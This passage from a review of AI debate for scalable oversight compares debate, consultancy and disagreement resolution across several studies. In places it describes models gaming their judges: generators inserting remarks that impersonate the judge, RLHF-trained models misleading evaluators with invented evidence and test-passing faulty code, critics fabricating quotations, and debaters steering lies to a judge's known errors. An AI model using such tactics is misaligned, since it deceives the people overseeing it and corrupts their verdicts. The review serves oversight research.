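| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +17.6 | +12 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
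| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +12.1 | −6 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | +11.2 | +1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped on three pairs and made no detectable difference on the other two, though gains of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Using that figure, the gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

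All five self-gaps were positive, meaning that every debater was better at judging its own model's answers than at producing them, even in the two pairs where debate failed. The critic–judge margin differed much more between pairs. The critic classified answers much better than the judge did from the answer alone in the pairs where debate helped, but no better or slightly worse in the pairs where it failed.

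Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer. This made no clear difference to the judge's score for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

### Whether the judge checked the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues argue that a better critic is not enough, because the judge also has to check what the critic says. They had Claude Opus read the judges' responses and record whether each judge had done its own work, for example by tracing the program or testing a rule against the grids. These are the shares of correct verdicts in which it had:

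| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked less once a critic was present. They tended to summarise what the debaters had said instead.

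Two programming debates illustrate the difference. One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n, so for three nodes it would accept the impossible totals 3 and 4. When the Qwen3.5 35B judge saw only the answer, it worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

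In the other debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had code to handle zero as a special case, and approved it with 99% confidence.

The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. For the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, the later rounds changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, with no overall improvement. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

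Rebuttals may matter more after training. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting the generator answer the critic helped a deliberately weakened judge, bringing the generator's accuracy close to what a stronger judge achieved without that reply.

These measurements also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges approved 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Many of those "wrong" answers were reasonable. In one task, the instructions said to count the days from 1 to 10 January including both dates, but the correct answer in the test was nine, so both debaters failed for answering ten. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

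### How far five pairs support the conclusion

The self-gap was at least 15.7 points in the three pairs where debate helped and at most 12.1 in the two where it didn't, so a cut-off of 14 points would have sorted all five correctly. Its sign couldn't separate the pairs, because it was always positive. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the gap does not predict the split.

That success is weak evidence, and so is the margin's. There are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five, so a quantity unrelated to debate would still rank the three pairs where debate helped highest one time in ten. Anyone who tries several quantities has a good chance of finding one that does this. Some plausible quantities did fail. For example, the debater's lead over the judge in solving problems was 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, where debate helped, and 13.2 points for the smaller pair, where it didn't.

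A follow-up experiment gives better evidence for the margin. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pair's debates but changed the judge, its instructions, or both:

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 |
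| Qwen3.5 122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 |

The critic stayed the same, but as the judge got better at evaluating programs without it, the critic–judge margin and the gain from debate both shrank. The original prompt had told the judge to be sceptical and look for failures, which made the smaller judge reject too many correct programs. Part of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from correcting errors caused by a poor prompt.

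Margin and gain also agree partly because both are measured from the same baseline, the judge's score on answers alone. The margin is the critic's score minus this baseline, and the gain from the critic's opening is the judge's score with the critic minus this baseline, so a lower baseline raises both. In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the margin and the gain had to be similar.

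Given that closeness, the judges may have mostly adopted the critic's verdicts rather than evaluated its arguments. With the critic's opening, the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 0.846 or 0.847 in all four versions of the follow-up. A stronger judge that weighed the arguments should usually do better than a weaker one, though the stronger judge here was the same model as the critic and may have shared its mistakes. The high checking rates suggest that the judges did more than copy, but one model produced those rates by reading the transcripts, and no human checked them. Showing some judges the critic's verdict without its reasons would have tested this more directly.

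The two explanations for debate's failures are also hard to separate, because in both unsuccessful pairs the critic had almost no advantage and the judge checked less. No pair combined a much better critic with a judge that seldom checked, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself.

Elasky and colleagues also call a positive self-gap "necessary but not sufficient" for debate to help. It wasn't sufficient in their data, but they can't show that it was necessary, because every pair had one. Because their self-gap is a difference in accuracy, a critic with a negative self-gap can still help a judge. The earlier verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a self-gap of −10 points when 90% of the answers are right, but its macro-F1 is 0.66. A judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones scores only 0.48, so it would gain 18 points by copying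 this critic.

The critics in this experiment were also more like reviewers than opponents. The published programming instructions described the exercise as a "collaborative" code review, in which the proposer and critic could both win, and the critic lost if it disagreed with a solution the judge accepted. Because the critic could agree with the proposer, the judge could learn something from its verdict even without its reasons.

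With the Claude pair, reading the critic's opening made the judge accept 33 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones than when it saw only the answer. The judge had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critic helped here mainly by getting it to accept more of them.

The critics also weren't trained to win. The experiment is good evidence that asking a more accurate model for a second opinion can improve a weaker judge's labels. It provides much less evidence about debate's central claim, which concerns opponents who do whatever persuades the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that the margin doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

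### When debaters can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a discussion in which either side could concede. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, drawn from three benchmarks, on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, acted as judges.

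In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and after each exchange each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In a third condition, double consultancy, the two models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments. The average accuracies were:

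| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's original answer | 64.6% |

Most of the large improvement that judges seem to get from debate could come from seeing a shortlist. The debaters proposed two answers, one of which was always right, so a random choice would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did no better than that after five turns of argument. In eight of the twelve combinations of benchmark, judge and model pair, they did better when the two models argued separately.

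In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each answer had one equally committed defender, so the judges had only the arguments to go on. The debaters were much better than the judges at answering questions, but that advantage didn't carry over to the judges' verdicts.

The success of disagreement resolution doesn't show that the judges could evaluate arguments either. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Final accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the stronger models agreed on the right answer. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, GPT-4o and Claude usually agreed on the wrong answer, and accuracy with the two judges was 38.6% and 37.5%.

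Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to find the truth. If both models had deliberately agreed on a false answer, these judges would have offered almost no protection. Resolution also beat debate only for weak judges. In the GPT-4o and Claude debates, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with resolution, while two groups of stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate.

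### People and models judging the same debates

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, but a person who thinks these airliners never existed is likely to believe that the policy encouraged research into them.

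Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The study included 507 judgments by people, spread over five conditions, and eight language models also acted as judges. These are the results for people and for six of the models, without any instructions about what the models should believe:

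| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single consultant instead of a debate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

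The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is broader than these results. GPT-5.2 improved, and most of the models had little room to improve because they already knew the answers. People started below 50%, so some of their improvement could be a return towards chance. A group that guessed again at random would have gained almost nine of the sixteen points on average. After the exercise, people who had read debates were about nine points more accurate than those who had heard consultants. With roughly 100 people in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

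To give the model judges more errors to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic and the other half to hold a true one, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, while the other three large commercial models changed by less than 2 points. But these judges may have been playing a role. They were instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, so their final answers partly depend on how they balanced the two instructions.

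Gemma gives the clearest evidence that debate can hurt a weak judge. It was right nearly three quarters of the time before the debate but only 47.5% of the time afterwards, which is no better than chance. A judge's accuracy would fall this far if it stopped relying on its own knowledge and then couldn't identify the better argument. Kenton and colleagues had earlier found a milder form of this effect with Gemma 7B.

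Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have classified these statements much better than Gemma did, although Carro and colleagues did not measure this. If so, debate did harm despite a large critic–judge margin. When debaters are assigned sides, the judge has to recognise the better argument, and the margin doesn't measure that ability.

### Can model judges stand in for people?

Experimenters use model judges because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. Testing a model judge directly makes sense if a model will label answers for training, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. If a person will be the judge, the model's verdicts are useful only as far as they predict the person's.

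Khan and colleagues' results show that how closely model judges match people depends on what debate is compared with. Debate raised accuracy over an unaided judge by 28 points for both people and models. But its lead over consultancy was 22 points for models and only 10 for people, because people were much better at resisting a misleading consultant. Model judges still ranked the three methods in the same order as people did.

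*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that every type of judge, human or model, assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Models told to adopt a human-like persona were more accurate than the people, who were right 70.1% of the time. This greater accuracy is useful in a judge, but it makes a model a poorer substitute for a person in an experiment, because debates that mislead people may not mislead the model.

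Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that a model can stand in for a person, because the two could make different mistakes. If each is right on 80% of two-way choices but they never make the same mistake, they agree on only 60%. An experiment with that model would give the right overall accuracy but would show the model's weaknesses instead of the person's.

There is reason to expect model judges to make different mistakes from human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) warns that a model may not reproduce human judgment on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs have a large influence. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts by a vote weighted by confidence, people's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate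 to 65.3% after it, but models' accuracy did not improve significantly.

None of these studies measured a critic–judge margin with a human judge, so the best evidence for the margin as a predictor comes only from model judges, on programming problems and grid puzzles, with critics that were free to agree.

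## Do the measurements hold when answers are trained to convince the judge?

Most of the error rates so far come from model answers that were meant to be correct. Debate's central claim is about lies, and a model trained to win debates will learn whichever lies win. A judge that catches most ordinary mistakes may still be easy to fool if someone searches for the ones it misses. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people deliberately planted flaws in summaries, but nobody chose those flaws because they had already fooled a particular reader.

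### Trying twenty wrong answers

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers, at random. A generator that submits one wrong answer to a question succeeds one time in ten. If it can try 20 wrong answers and keep any that the judge accepts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

`1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88`

The judge is still as accurate on each answer, and a test on randomly chosen wrong answers would still give an error rate of 10%. But on 88% of questions, the generator now has a wrong answer that the judge accepts. To bring that share back down to 10%, the judge would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

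This calculation assumes that the 20 attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. If all the judge's errors fell on one tenth of the questions, where it would accept anything, 20 attempts would succeed no more often than one. Correlation can also help the generator. If the judge tends to accept any answer written in a confident tone, the generator can use that tone every time and needs only one attempt. Reinforcement learning finds such patterns because it tries many answers and makes whatever the accepted ones have in common more frequent, so the trained model no longer needs to test its answers on the judge.

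In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a generator learned from a weaker judge's verdicts with no critic present. It began to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

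### Training on human approval

Human judges had already proved vulnerable in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge answers from models before and after standard training on human feedback. The tasks were questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

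Training made the models better at convincing the human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

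An increase of that size could remove much of a measured gap. In the first example of one hundred answers, the verifier accepted right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If it accepted wrong answers 24 points more often and right answers no more often, that gap would shrink to 26 points. The evaluators worked under tight time limits and without a critic, so these results don't show that a debate judge would do as badly.

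### Training against a small verifier

Training to satisfy a weaker judge can also make answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained three kinds of model on grade-school mathematics:

- a small verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct
- a "helpful" prover, which earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted
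- a "sneaky" prover, which earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The researchers trained the provers and the verifier in alternating rounds, so each new version of the verifier was trained on tricks that had fooled the previous one. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions were harder to check.

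People became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. Training made honest solutions clearer, but it also made wrong solutions more convincing, and only the small verifier could adapt to them. A test that used only the helpful prover's solutions would have shown that checking had become easier.

The method also needs an answer key, both to train the verifier and to decide which prover to reward. Developers have no answer key for the questions where they most need oversight. Neither prover faces an opponent that argues back, so the experiment tests only part of what debate proposes.

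### Steering towards the judge's errors

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in debate in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Judge hacking means exploiting a judge's biases or mistakes to win. According to Carro and colleagues, who build on this work, it shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a protocol must therefore hold up against every claim an adversary could reach, not just perform well on average claims.

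A recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, gives a dishonest debater many places to put a lie. Splitting a claim in two ten times produces 1,024 small questions, and the debate can end at any of them. If the judge has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each question wrong, there is a 64% chance that the judge gets at least one wrong. A debater who knows which one can put the lie there, just as Alice could use the judge's belief that 91 is prime.

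Voudouris and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a jury whose members differ from one another. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of lies and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts 2.8% of lies, and a generator with 20 attempts gets a lie accepted on 43% of questions, compared with 88% for a single judge. With seven judges, the figure is about 5%. If the same lies fool all the judges, adding more judges makes no difference.

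Carro and colleagues tested this idea with panels of language models that read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven drawn from several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% before discussion to 64.3% after. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In these single-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. Because the debaters argued for statements the researchers had written in advance, the results apply to average claims, not to lies selected to fool a panel.

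Another approach is to design the protocol around the errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that a person is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. It sketches a debate in which Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, can alter some of the person's answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds even if a few answers are wrong. The error rate would have to stay that low on the questions that trained debaters steer towards, which may be stranger than those in a typical test.

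Random checks can give a guarantee that selecting for convincing answers doesn't weaken. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a single requirement at random will expose a conflict at least 5% of the time. The model can't lower that figure by presenting the schedule more persuasively, as long as the organiser chooses the requirement after seeing the schedule and checks it correctly. But 5% is low, and few research plans or essays break down into a list of requirements to sample from.

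### When the opponent trains too

Defenders of debate can reply that in all these failures the judge faces a persuader alone. In debate, the opponent is trained too, and training rewards it for learning to refute any lie that keeps winning. Measuring how often an unaided judge accepts the most persuasive lies is therefore too harsh a test of debate, while counting only the ordinary mistakes it accepts is too lenient. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, which supports this reply.

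However, a critic can also search for invalid objections that the judge will uphold. In the most favourable case of the earlier one-objection calculation, the judge upheld 70% of valid objections and 30% of invalid ones, and debate rejected wrong answers 32 percentage points more often than right ones. Suppose the critic can try five versions of each objection and use any that the judge would uphold. If the attempts are independent, the judge upholds at least one version of 99.8% of valid objections and 83% of invalid ones. The difference in rejection rates then shrinks to 13 points, even though the judge is still more likely to uphold a valid objection on each attempt.

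Which of these effects is stronger depends on the judge, the protocol and the training, so the effects have to be measured after both sides have trained. The test would use questions kept out of training and measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, how often the critic's objections are valid, and how often the judge upholds valid and invalid objections. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the judge's performance is still falling. The results should be compared with those for a generator trained on the same judge's verdicts with no opponent.

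A worst-case version would also train a generator rewarded only for wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let the critic train in response. The results should be separated by question type, since an average can hide a systematic error.

### What happened to judges during debate training

Several experiments have partly tested this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. Training debaters to win made model judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not. This is direct evidence for the reply, since one of the trained debaters was always defending a wrong answer. But the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate tends to do well in that setting even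 without training.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result in mathematics, where the judge can see everything. The experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as judge. In the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It sometimes called the solution correct in its first statement and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

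The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and ended higher than that of a proposer trained without a critic. This can happen because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If nine answers in ten are right, its verdicts are correct only 28% of the time, but a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Wells and colleagues ran each protocol with a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

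Kenton and colleagues used harder mathematics problems and more capable models, and found that debate training helped the judge stay accurate. They measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. (The verifier in the first example of one hundred answers scores 0.53.) The correlation fell steadily when the generator trained alone, but stayed stable for much longer when it trained against a critic. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability may matter more than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

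The protection depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. In both this experiment and the one by Wells and colleagues, a critic rewarded only for rejections learned to object whether or not anything was wrong.

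It is unclear how much training the critic helps. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by generating many attempts and selecting those that did best with the judge. Selection sometimes overfitted to the judge, and extra rounds of debate reduced this. Optimising both sides did no better than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than having none. The two results may be compatible, because selecting among a model's outputs can't find strategies that the model would almost never try, while reinforcement learning can reach them gradually.

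The judge could also be trained, as it was in the prover–verifier games, but the judges in the two mathematics experiments never learned from the tricks that fooled them. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* argues that debate experiments should train the judge, and found that debate was only about as effective as consultancy when they did. If that holds beyond image tasks, debate's advantage in other experiments could come partly from compensating for a judge that can't adapt.

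None of these training experiments used human judges or reported separately how often the judge upheld valid and invalid objections. The mathematics experiments also lack the worst-case test. Kenton and colleagues instructed some generators to give wrong answers, but correct solutions earned more reward, so the generators learned to ignore the instruction. A generator that gained nothing from being right would have had to keep looking for a wrong answer that convinced the judge.
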